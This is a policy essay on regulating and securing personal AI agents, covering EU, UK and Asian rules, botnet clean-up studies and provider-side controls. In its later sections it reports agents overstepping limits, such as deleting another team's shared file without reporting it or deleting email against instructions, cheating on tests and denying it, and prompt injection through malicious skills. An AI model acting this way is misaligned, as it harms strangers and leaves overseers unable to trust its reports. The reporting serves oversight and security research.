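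Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied since April 2024. It bans factory passwords that many units share. It also requires manufacturers to tell the public how to report a flaw and how long they will supply security updates, though they can choose any period. Importers and retailers have duties too. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

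Researchers have little evidence on whether either law has reduced infections, and more would be hard to collect. Both laws apply to newly sold devices, but botnets also include old devices and those sold in other countries. A manufacturer that changes its passwords for California may well change them everywhere, which would leave researchers no unaffected group for comparison. Botnets as large as Aisuru show that the laws have not ended the problem, but it might have been worse without them.

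Neither law covers OpenClaw on a laptop. Both apply to physical products. California's does not make manufacturers responsible for unrelated software that users add, and Britain's exempts most laptops and desktop computers. California's law would apply to a small home computer sold with an agent already installed, and Britain's might, depending on whether the machine counted as a desktop computer. The idea behind both laws would still suit agents, because an open control panel lets strangers in much as a shared factory password does.

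### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes much further. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings and no known flaws that attackers can exploit. Where it makes sense, a product must install security updates automatically and record relevant activity, though the user can turn both off. Products must also disrupt the services of other devices and networks as little as possible, which directly protects third parties.

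Manufacturers do not have to do most of this yet, but since 11 September 2026 they have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month. These duties also cover products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

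Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to deal with flaws for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). This addresses the steady supply of insecure devices, which Censys blamed for Aisuru's recovery, but it will not fix the millions of cameras and routers that people already own.

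National authorities will enforce the Act, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). *EU CRA Article 14 Hits Sep 11* (Callahan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of global turnover. It is too early to measure any effect. Companies preparing for 2027 lacked an official technical standard to follow, since by late July the EU had not formally listed one for any type of product, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

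### Does an agent count as a product?

Under the European Commission's July guidance, software that people download and run themselves is a product, but software that runs on the supplier's computers usually is not. An agent bought and installed on a laptop is therefore covered, while one used only through a website probably is not.

A phone app, however, is a product, and the Act also covers any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the app needs for one of its functions. The cloud part of an agent like dots might therefore be subject to the Act when its owner uses an app but not when they open it in a browser, even though the risk to strangers is the same. The guidance is not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

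Some agents may face stricter checks because the Act lists certain products as "important", including general-purpose assistants for smart homes. Orrick explains that the classification depends on a product's core function, so an agent that mainly answers email would not be listed just because it can also turn on the lights.

Free software is largely exempt. Someone who charges for a program is its manufacturer, but a program given away generally does not count as being on the market under the Act. Asking for donations does not change this, even if they exceed the project's costs, unless users effectively have to donate to get access. A free program can still count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other products, or requires personal data for purposes beyond improving security or compatibility. People who contribute code without controlling the project have no duties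 under the Act.

OpenClaw is free, so most of the Act probably does not apply to it. A company or foundation that supports its development over the long term might be an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report problems to the extent that it takes part in development, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The authorities cannot fine stewards. A company that sells a product containing OpenClaw's code has full duties for that product. Callahan's headline that every AI agent product has a 24-hour reporting deadline is therefore too broad.

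Minimum security rules are hard to apply to prompt injection, even for agents that are clearly products. Programmers can find an ordinary flaw in particular lines of code, repair it and test the repair. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) points out that nobody can repair a model this precisely, and that even after retraining it is hard to confirm that a weakness has gone. If the authorities treated prompt injection as a known exploitable flaw, no company could lawfully sell an agent that reads email.

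The July guidance is less strict. It accepts some remaining risk once a manufacturer has taken appropriate measures, but if the available measures are not enough, the manufacturer may have to change what the product does. For an agent, that could mean removing one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta", for instance by letting it write only to people its owner has approved.

The Act is also written for products that stay much the same until the manufacturer changes them. An agent can gain a new ability whenever its owner adds a skill, and Muse can build its own tools. The manufacturer can therefore assess the risks of an agent as sold, but not of everything its customers' agents will be able to do a year later.

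### Does a private owner have any duty?

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to people who put products on the market, so an owner who only runs an agent has no duties under it. An owner who writes a skill and gives it away is probably exempt too, but one who sells it could count as a manufacturer.

The EU's AI Act has rules for "deployers", people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, but the definition excludes anyone using one "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". A person whose agent books gym classes is therefore not a deployer. The football club treasurer is harder to classify, because she is an unpaid volunteer but uses her agent for the club's work. Her status would make little practical difference, since most of the deployers' duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring. The new frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois bind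 large developers of advanced models and place no duties on private owners.

European data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to giving some owners a duty, though it exempts purely personal and household activities. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about fellow volunteers on a web page, because publishing information to the whole internet is not a private activity. An owner in Europe whose agent publishes an attack on a named person might therefore be liable under the GDPR. The football club would also have to keep parents' details secure, whether or not the treasurer used an agent to read them. A man whose agent reads letters from his friends would probably be exempt, even though his friends' secrets could leak just as easily.

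### Advice, workplace bans and private use

Governments have said a good deal about personal agents, nearly all of it advice. After the gym case, Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access. It recommended human approval, particularly when an agent might affect other users or outside services. It also told businesses with online services to scan their software for flaws and to expect agents to find and exploit them quickly.

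This concern for other users is unusual. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) gives individuals sensible precautions, such as keeping passwords and financial records out of the agent's reach, but most of them mainly protect the owner. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner warned organisations and the public about risks to personal data (PCPD, 2026). In February the Dutch data protection authority advised people not to run OpenClaw on systems holding sensitive data, and reminded organisations of its powers under the GDPR (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*). Germany's information security office reportedly wanted only IT experts to use OpenClaw (osna.fm, *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*).

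China's government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. It issued only advice for private users, although news stories often describe China as having banned OpenClaw. A security platform run by the industry ministry published six things to do and six to avoid, reprinted in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026). One warning was not to let the agent read documents from untrusted sources, which is hard to follow if the agent answers email. Guidelines of 22 March advised individuals to use a dedicated device or an isolated virtual machine, according to Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

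A separate set of Chinese rules, in force since 15 July, concerns humanlike AI. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026), these rules led ByteDance and Alibaba to withdraw AI companions that their users had created. Some reports call these companions "agents", but the rules do not ban software that books flights.

In South Korea the restrictions came from employers. Naver, Kakao and the marketplace app Danggeun told staff in February not to use OpenClaw at work, and Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices, according to Financial News (2026). Kakao does not object to OpenClaw in general, since it has connected the agent to its developer platform, which offers tools for calendars, maps and gifts (Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw*). The country's privacy regulator discussed the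 risks of agents in March, but MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026) describes only concerns, not restrictions. None of these measures, in Asia or in Europe, stops the general public from running OpenClaw at home.

The United States began by asking the public how to measure and improve agents' security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, did so in January 2026 through the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that worries about security hold back adoption, and that familiar security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help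 people share information and promote standards. The report summarises opinions and sets no rules, and the people who answer such a request are not a representative sample.

### What a minimum standard could contain

The official advice overlaps enough to suggest a short list of rules. The table shows how each one would affect third parties.

| Rule | Harm to strangers it could prevent | Harm it would not prevent |
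|---|---|---|
| No open control panel | Fraud by a thief who gives the agent orders through the panel | Attacks through emails, web pages or skills |
| Automatic updates | Takeovers through flaws the developers have already fixed | Attacks on new flaws, and most prompt injection |
| Vetted skills | Fraud using passwords that a malicious skill has stolen | Harm by an agent with no malicious skills |
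| Limited permissions | Leaks and messages the agent had no need to be able to send | Misuse of access that the task does require |
| Approval for irreversible acts | A cancelled booking, a misdirected payment or a published attack | Acts that an owner approves without reading |
| Activity records | None at the time, but they help victims prove what happened | Harm that nobody links to an agent |

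The control panel is the easiest place to start. By default, the software should accept connections only from the owner's computer. Remote access should require an encrypted connection and a strong login. OpenClaw's defaults did not require a login for remote access, according to the Chinese alert that Cui describes. Changing a default takes almost no work, and anyone can check the result by scanning the internet.

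Updates matter more for agents than for many programs because new flaws appear so quickly. One set of OpenClaw updates fixed 67 security problems, most rated "high", according to heise online's *Over 60 security vulnerabilities in AI assistant OpenClaw resolved*. The Chinese ministry's platform recommends automatic reminders, followed by a backup, a restart and a check that the update worked. Many owners will skip some of those steps, so it would be better if the software installed security fixes itself. A faulty or malicious update would then reach every owner at once, but developers can reduce that risk by sending each update to a small group first.

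Vetting skills takes much more work. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each skill, checking 10,000 of them takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and every new version needs another check. The ministry advises owners to read a skill's code themselves before installing it and to avoid any skill that asks for a password, but few owners can read code. A store could review its most popular skills first and have agents install only reviewed ones unless the owner decides otherwise. This would also protect owners against HalluSquatting, because an attacker's skill under an invented name would not be on the reviewed list.

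### Permissions and approvals that protect other people

Most official advice on permissions covers isolating the agent from the rest of the owner's computer. That protects the owner's files but not third parties, as the MJ Rathbun case showed. To protect third parties, permissions also have to limit what the agent can do to them. An agent that only sorts mail does not need permission to send it. An agent that does send mail could be restricted to taking orders from its owner, which would probably have stopped the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* who obtained other people's emails by asking for them.

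Approval rules often focus on irreversible acts. Hayum and colleagues classify draft emails and pending code changes as lower-risk because someone can undo them, unlike money transfers or data deletion. In the gym case, however, the agent cancelled the stranger's place and only then reported that it could not restore it. A better rule would also require approval before an agent changes anything that belongs to another person, even if the change seems reversible.

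The harness, the program that carries out the model's actions, has to enforce the requirement to ask the owner for approval. Telling the model to ask first is not enough; Summer Yue's agent deleted her email despite being told to confirm. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends that organisations use approval systems and permission gates in addition to written instructions. Approval requests should also go to a separate device, such as the owner's phone, because a thief who controls the agent's panel could otherwise approve fraudulent actions.

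Narrow approval rules are fairly cheap. If the agent asks only about payments, deletions, publications and changes to other people's property, it might make five requests a week. At 20 seconds each and $15 an hour, answering them would cost about $22 a year, compared with over $200 for answering 200 prompts a week. Owners are also more likely to read five requests than 200.

### Records and repeated requests

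Activity records would help victims recover losses, which would give owners a reason to take care. But a record on an owner's laptop is useful only to someone who already suspects that owner. Harm would be easier to trace if an agent's messages and bookings also carried a reference number that a court could link to the agent's records.

OpenClaw stores its records by default in a temporary folder, which many computers empty when they restart. The Singapore agency advises organisations to move them somewhere permanent, and a rule could make permanent storage the default for everyone. The records should contain the time, type and destination of each action but not the full text of messages, because that would create another copy of other people's messages that a thief could steal.

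None of the six rules reduces congestion, so a standard for shared infrastructure also needs a limit on repeated requests. If the agents in the campsite example checked every 15 minutes by default instead of every minute, they would load 192,000 pages a day instead of about 2.9 million. Owners would learn of a free pitch a few minutes later, but their chances against one another would hardly change because all of them would be equally delayed. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to limit disruption to other services might already support such a rule for agents that companies sell.

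### Who would ignore the rules?

An owner can turn off a safeguard, and anyone can publish a copy of OpenClaw without it. Such evasion would weaken a rule but not make it useless. Suppose that half of the 300 people in the invented example obey a rule requiring care, and the other half, who are otherwise similar, carry on as before. The net gain is $6,650 a year, compared with a loss of $6,250 without the rule. If only a quarter obey, there is still a net gain of $200 a year.

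The people who evade the rule may be the most dangerous, which would make these results too optimistic. But many owners of exposed agents probably never chose to be careless, because OpenClaw's defaults opened the panel for them. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), the case study behind Singapore's advice, says accepting greater risk should be a deliberate decision, not the result of settings the owner overlooked. A safe default would protect third parties from owners who never look at the settings, but it would do little about someone like MJ Rathbun's owner, who told the agent not to ask.

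Agents cannot easily shut out other agents that break the rules. Hayum and colleagues note that Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, secures the connection but does not show who built the other agent or which model it runs. They also argue that no single configuration suits every agent. That is a good reason to keep a compulsory standard short and leave out detailed technical methods. The standard could still ban control panels that anyone can open without a login, since it is hard to think of a household agent that needs one.

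### What small projects can afford

Suppose a law required a yearly audit of every agent program, at $200,000 each. The audit would cost two cents per owner for a program with ten million owners, and $400 per owner for a program with 500. In the invented example, making a careless owner careful is worth only $100 a year. So even if the audit made every owner careful, it would be worthwhile only for programs with more than 2,000 owners.

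Volunteers have no revenue to pay for complying with security rules. Stenberg's team at curl already struggles to answer security reports, and more paperwork would leave it less time to fix flaws. The EU avoided imposing that burden by exempting most free software, but the exemption also covers OpenClaw, where the problem of open panels is best documented.

A law could instead place very few duties on free projects and more on businesses. Anyone who publishes agent software would have to ship it with a closed panel, a working update system and approval requests turned on. These are mostly one-off changes to the code, and a project could comply without an audit. Companies that sell agents would also have to vet skills, keep records and report attacks. Even the lighter duties might lead some volunteers to stop publishing, so lawmakers could require a regulator to request a correction before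 imposing any penalty.

A free skill store with hundreds of thousands of installations is a difficult case because volunteers may run it, yet one malicious skill there can endanger the contacts of thousands of owners. Lawmakers could base the duty to vet skills on the number of installations instead of on revenue, and let companies that profit from the store's skills share the cost. If nobody will pay for vetting, the agent could at least block unreviewed skills from accessing messages and saved passwords.

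## Should model and network providers act instead of owners?

Even under sensible rules, some owners will never install an update or read a warning. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if someone else was more to blame. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider. For personal agents, the least-cost avoider is often the company that supplies the model, hosts the agent, runs the skill store or operates the website, because one change by that company affects thousands or millions of agents.

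Suppose ten million people run agents as carelessly as the owners in the invented example, so that each agent does $200 of expected damage a year, including damage to its owner. Taking care would cost each owner $60 a year and prevent $160 of that damage. Suppose also that the model's supplier can build a filter that stops half of all incidents for $50 million a year. The filter would cost $5 per agent and prevent $100 of the damage each agent does.

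Owners' care is still worthwhile with the filter in place, because it would prevent another $80 of damage and costs $60. But it would save the owner only $20 instead of $40, so he has even less reason to take care. If the filter stopped three quarters of incidents, care would prevent only $40 of damage, which is less than it costs, so owners shouldn't be asked to take it.

A supplier may still not build the filter, because it pays the $5 while strangers get most of the benefit. Internet providers faced the same choice with botnets, and researchers have measured what happened.

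### National campaigns against Conficker

Internet providers can find out which of their customers have infected machines, and they know how to reach them. Several countries therefore set up national clean-up programmes. These typically collected reports of infected machines, passed them to internet providers so they could warn customers, and offered help through a website and sometimes a call centre.

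*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tested the programmes using data on Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Security researchers soon took over the web addresses it used to get instructions, and its makers abandoned it. The infected machines kept contacting those addresses, which left a record of most of the botnet from 2009 to 2014. The paper compared infections per broadband subscriber in 62 countries. Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had programmes by late 2011, and Finland had run one since 2005.

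After its peak, the botnet shrank by 37% a year in the median country. The rate was about 23% in the slowest countries and over 50% in the fastest, and countries with programmes were scattered across the range. The difference between countries with and without programmes had a p-value of 0.54, which means that if the programmes had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

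In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. People with infected computers were apparently less likely than others to upgrade or replace them, so the campaigns were trying to reach the least attentive owners.

The comparison could have missed a modest effect, since few countries had programmes and those countries weren't chosen at random. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. But the internet providers may have been the weak point. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that providers had received the Conficker reports, and Asghari and colleagues suspect that the providers did little with them because the botnet no longer received commands. Ignoring the reports would have been a mistake, because about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus,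 a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6% when the team compared them day by day.

### Cutting off infected homes

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) later tested what happens when a provider does act. They worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai-infected devices to three groups. The provider emailed one group, quarantined another, and left the third alone for two weeks.

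Quarantined customers received the email too, but they could reach only 41 approved sites, such as webmail and online banking. Any other address led to a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. They could restore their connection by filling in a form about the steps they had taken. The team counted customers as clean after 14 days only if no infection reappeared in the next three weeks. The table also includes three groups that the team observed without random assignment.

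| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine with an older notice (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper sister brand, no notice (not randomised) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice (not randomised) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

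The 92% cleanup rate under quarantine overstates its effect, because 74% of customers who received no notice also got rid of Mirai. Restarting a device removes Mirai, so many people probably removed it by accident. Quarantine added 18 percentage points, clearing about two thirds of the infections that would otherwise have lasted. The groups were small, but the difference between quarantine and no notice was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Email had no detectable effect.

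Quarantine worked partly because people saw the notice. When researchers phoned customers later, only 6 of the 16 in the email group remembered reading the message, compared with all 18 in the quarantine group. Quarantine also gave customers a reason to act. Of the 137 customers quarantined in the two studies, 57 told the provider they had disconnected a device, compared with 3 of the 40 who only got an email.

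Quarantined customers did not need to understand the problem to get rid of the infection. About a third of them ran antivirus software on a computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. These customers took longer than the others, but 90% of them were clean within two weeks.

It remains unclear why only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group were infected again over the next five months, when most of the vulnerable devices in the team's laboratory caught Mirai again within an hour.

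### What quarantine cost customers

Of the 137 quarantined customers, 22 told the provider that they could not work, and 6 threatened to cancel their contracts. Some ran small businesses from home and lost income. For every 100 customers it cut off, the provider gained about 18 extra clean-ups and left about 16 people unable to work.

Çetin and colleagues do not report how many customers the provider blocked by mistake, but there were probably some. The provider worked from a daily list of infected connections. In the group that received no notice, about 37% of infections disappeared within an hour, so the provider may well have cut off some customers whose devices were already clean. These customers would have suffered the same disruption and then searched for an infection that was no longer there. They could use the form to end the quarantine quickly at first, but anyone quarantined twice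 more within 30 days had to ask the provider's staff, and some customers wanted those staff to be available in the evenings and at weekends.

Noroozian writes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantining "works but is costly". Only a fraction of providers did it, because it costs money to run and angry customers may leave. Çetin and colleagues think governments might have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

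### What hosting companies could block

A home internet provider would struggle to police agents, since an agent's encrypted traffic looks much like its owner's. Companies that rent out servers are in a better position because they can scan their customers' servers for open panels and block outside access to a panel until the owner sets up a login. The agent can keep answering mail in the meantime, so the owner loses much less than a quarantined household. In SecurityScorecard's February count, 45% of the exposed OpenClaw panels ran on Alibaba's cloud, so Alibaba alone could have reached the owners of about 18,000 of them.

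Blocking might also achieve more with agents than it did with Mirai, because most Mirai infections went away without help, whereas an open panel stays open until somebody closes it.

### How much the choice of model matters

A host can do little about an agent that harms strangers while working for its owner. The model's supplier can train it to refuse such actions or to ask first, and some suppliers seem to have done this much better than others. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios.

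*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include fooling the test's scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

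| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The order near the top is uncertain, since the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Rates also vary between models from the same company, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. An owner who wants to protect strangers from overreach may do more by switching models than by changing any setting. A service that chooses the model for its customers makes this decision for all of them.

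These percentages do not show how often agents harm strangers. The scenarios give agents a chance to cheat, which many everyday errands don't, and some kinds of cheating deceive only the person who set the task. The test also doesn't cover congestion or hijacking. Gray Swan measures resistance to prompt injection separately, and the newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, so the model that cheats least may not be the hardest to hijack.

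Complaints from real users also look different. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. The largest category, overeagerness, covered 43.4% of reports, while only 6.0% involved what researchers call reward hacking. Strangers seem most likely to suffer from unauthorised access, which appeared in 6.6% of reports, and unauthorised messages, which appeared in 2.0%. Nobody verified these reports, and users can't report harm they never hear about.

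Owners can reduce cheating by telling their agents not to cheat, but this doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Strict instructions and a warning that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and instructions made four models cheat more. An agent's maker could test such instructions on its own model and include the ones that work, so that each owner doesn't have to discover them.

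### Detecting abuse among ten million agents

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check, so someone has to examine what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The institute uses a language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats the figures as lower bounds because the search may miss some cases.

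Such records are still useful. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent on the list managed to disable its monitors or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But many of the cases come from METR's own tests, not from agents run by private owners.

Catching harmful agents without also stopping harmless ones is harder. Suppose attackers hijack 1,000 of a supplier's ten million agents in a month, and the supplier's monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless agents. It would flag 900 hijacked agents and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 11 out of 12 alerts would be false.

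If the supplier suspended all these accounts, 10,000 people would lose their agents even though the agents had nothing to repair. It could instead hold only outgoing messages and payments, and ask the owner on his phone whether he ordered them. Most innocent owners would then lose a minute or two. Judging by the Mirai experiment, owners are far more likely to respond to a held payment than to a warning email. The supplier could suspend the account if the owner didn't answer or the same problem kept returning.

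Monitoring also invades people's privacy, including that of correspondents who never chose the supplier. The supplier's computers already process whatever the agent reads, but storing it and letting staff look at it intrudes further. In the example, if staff investigated every alert, they would open the records of 10,000 innocent owners a month. To reduce this intrusion, software could check only whom the agent writes to, how often, and what it pays, and staff could read the text only if an owner disputes a decision. That would probably catch a sudden burst of payment requests, but it would miss a secret leaked in an ordinary-looking reply.

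### Models that run at home

A supplier cannot monitor or suspend an open-weight model that an owner has downloaded and runs at home. The objection is serious because the open-weight models in Gray Swan's tracker, from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, were among the worst (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Stricter suppliers may also drive some owners to these models.

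However, many owners would have to leave before this cancelled out the benefit. Suppose a supplier cuts its model's cheating rate from 14.1% to 4.1%, the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and owners who dislike the new restrictions switch to an open-weight model that cheats 44.1% of the time. The average returns to 14.1% only if a quarter of the owners switch. The true threshold may be lower, because the owners most eager to escape supervision may also be those whose agents do the most harm.

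For now, model suppliers could probably monitor and cut off most agents, since three companies dominate the supply of models. Many people who choose an open-weight model rent it from a hosting company, which could do the same.

### Vetting skills

The case for acting centrally is especially strong for popular skills. OpenClaw's second-most-downloaded skill had 212,000 recorded installations. If everyone who installed it spent half an hour reading the code first, they would spend 106,000 hours in total. A reviewer at the store could read the same code in half an hour, and would probably do it better.

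The store could also reserve the names that models invent. In the HalluSquatting tests, nearly every attempt to install that skill produced the same wrong name, so reserving that name would have kept it from an attacker. The store could repeat the test for its most popular skills whenever a major new model comes out, and owners would not need to do anything.

For less popular skills, a store might rely on automatic scans and have people check only those that ask for unusual permissions. But scanners can miss a harmful skill, because it can consist of instructions in plain English, with no harmful code to find. It can also behave well during the review and later fetch new instructions from its author's website. The store therefore needs to be able to disable copies that owners have already installed. However, an attacker who gained control of that ability could disable security tools on thousands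 of machines.

### How an agent identifies itself

Websites can protect themselves from agents whose suppliers and owners do nothing, but it helps to know which visitors are agents. The simplest way to identify them is by a label in each request that names the program making it, though anyone can fake the label or leave it out. A site can also check whether the request comes from an internet address that the supplier has published. This works for an agent running on the supplier's computers, but not for one running on a laptop at home.

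Digital signatures are more reliable. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its agent signs each request with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key. Each signature also covers the website's address and an expiry time, so a thief who copies one can't use it on another site or after it expires. Web Bot Auth is one version of this method.

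Few agents use signatures so far. A site that required them in the third quarter of 2026 would have turned away nearly 98% of legitimate agent sessions, going by Hinton's figure of 2.3% for that quarter. Some owners may depend on their agents, such as a blind person whose agent fills in forms that her screen reader can't handle. Volunteers who write free agent software may also struggle to get websites to recognise their keys.

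A signature also gives a victim too little evidence, because it doesn't identify the agent's owner and remains valid if the agent is hijacked. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, call for ways to trace an agent's actions and permissions across systems and over time, so that investigators can reconstruct how authority passed from one agent to another.

The supplier could allow such tracing without revealing every owner's name to every site by giving each owner a different code for each site. A booking site could recognise and block a returning owner, but two sites could not compare codes to track the owner. If someone suffered harm, a court could order the supplier to reveal the name. This would not work for an OpenClaw owner who uses a downloaded model, because there is no supplier to issue the code.

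### Limits, charges and favouritism

Often a website doesn't need to know whether a visitor is an agent. The campsite could itself limit each account to one check every 15 minutes, whatever an agent's default setting. Few people check more often than that by hand, so the limit would hardly affect anyone without an agent. Accounts would have to be hard to create in bulk, since otherwise an owner could open fifteen and check every minute.

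The site could also charge for heavy use. At a tenth of a cent per page, an agent that checks once a minute costs its owner $1.44 a day, while a person who checks three times a day pays less than a cent. This works much like a corrective charge, except that the site sets the price and keeps the money. A site with no competitors might charge far more than the load costs to serve.

Volunteer projects like curl and matplotlib have less power to set terms. The platforms that host them could offer every project the same tools, such as a limit on how many code changes a new account can propose each week. A platform could build these tools once for thousands of projects that lack the time to build their own.

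Companies that control access may also use safety as an excuse to favour their own agents. Amazon, which has its own AI shopping assistant, has taken Perplexity to court and blocked Muse. It may have good security reasons, but it also gains if shoppers can't use a rival's agent. Model suppliers and skill stores could also apply stricter checks to competitors. As in Zhang and Xu's model, the threat of being blocked may discourage investment in useful agents.

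Lawmakers could require large sites to publish their limits, apply them equally to their own agents, and give a reason when they block someone else's. Amazon could still block an agent that overloaded its servers or ignored its purchase limits, but it would have to apply the same limits to its own assistant.

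## Does protecting the group justify restricting individual use?

Model suppliers, websites and governments can all restrict people's use of agents, but they need a good reason. Vaccination also protects the people whom a vaccinated person would otherwise have infected, which is one reason many governments make some vaccinations compulsory. If attacks spread from agent to agent as infections do, the same argument might justify requiring all owners to protect their agents.

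### How herd protection works

An infection's reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes in a population with no protection. Suppose R is 3. If half the population is immune, one infection causes only 1.5 new ones, so the outbreak grows more slowly. If 70% are immune, it causes 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks until it ends.

If a share *v* of the population is immune, one infection causes R(1 − *v*) new ones. That number is below 1 when *v* is above the herd threshold, 1 − 1/R. The threshold is 67% for an R of 3. It rises to 80% for an R of 5 and 95% for an R of 20, according to *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target*. Above the threshold, people who aren't immune are also safe from a large outbreak, an effect called herd protection.

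Vaccines and security precautions sometimes fail, so more people have to adopt them. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* divides the threshold by the share of people for whom the vaccine works. With an R of 3 and a precaution that works 80% of the time, 83% of people must adopt it. If it works 60% of the time, the required share is 111%, so even if everyone adopted it, each infection would cause 1.2 new ones.

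Immunity below the herd threshold, 67% in this example, still protects others. In the standard model of a single outbreak with an R of 3, about 94% of people catch the infection if nobody is immune. If half are immune, 58% of the others catch it, and if 60% are immune, 31% do. Above the threshold, one more immune person does very little to protect anyone else. Herd protection is therefore a reason to protect enough people rather than everyone, which leaves room for exemptions.

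### Hubs and identical software

The formula assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Suppose that 99 of every 100 agents have 5 contacts each, and the other is a hub that runs a large group chat and has 500. An attack passes between contacts 10% of the time. It spreads fast, because about half of everyone's contacts are hubs, and an infected hub infects about 50 others. A calculation based on the average of about 10 contacts per agent would miss this, because it would give only about one new infection from each existing one. Protecting just the hubs, which are 1% of the agents, would make the attack die out, because each infection would then cause at most 0.5 new ones on average.

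*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) explains how computer viruses could persist while infecting only a tiny share of computers. Between 1996 and 2000, virus strains typically survived for 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software could usually remove them within weeks of their appearance. In a network where some machines, called hubs, have vastly more links than others, the infection rate a virus needs to persist falls to zero as the network grows, so even a slow virus can survive.

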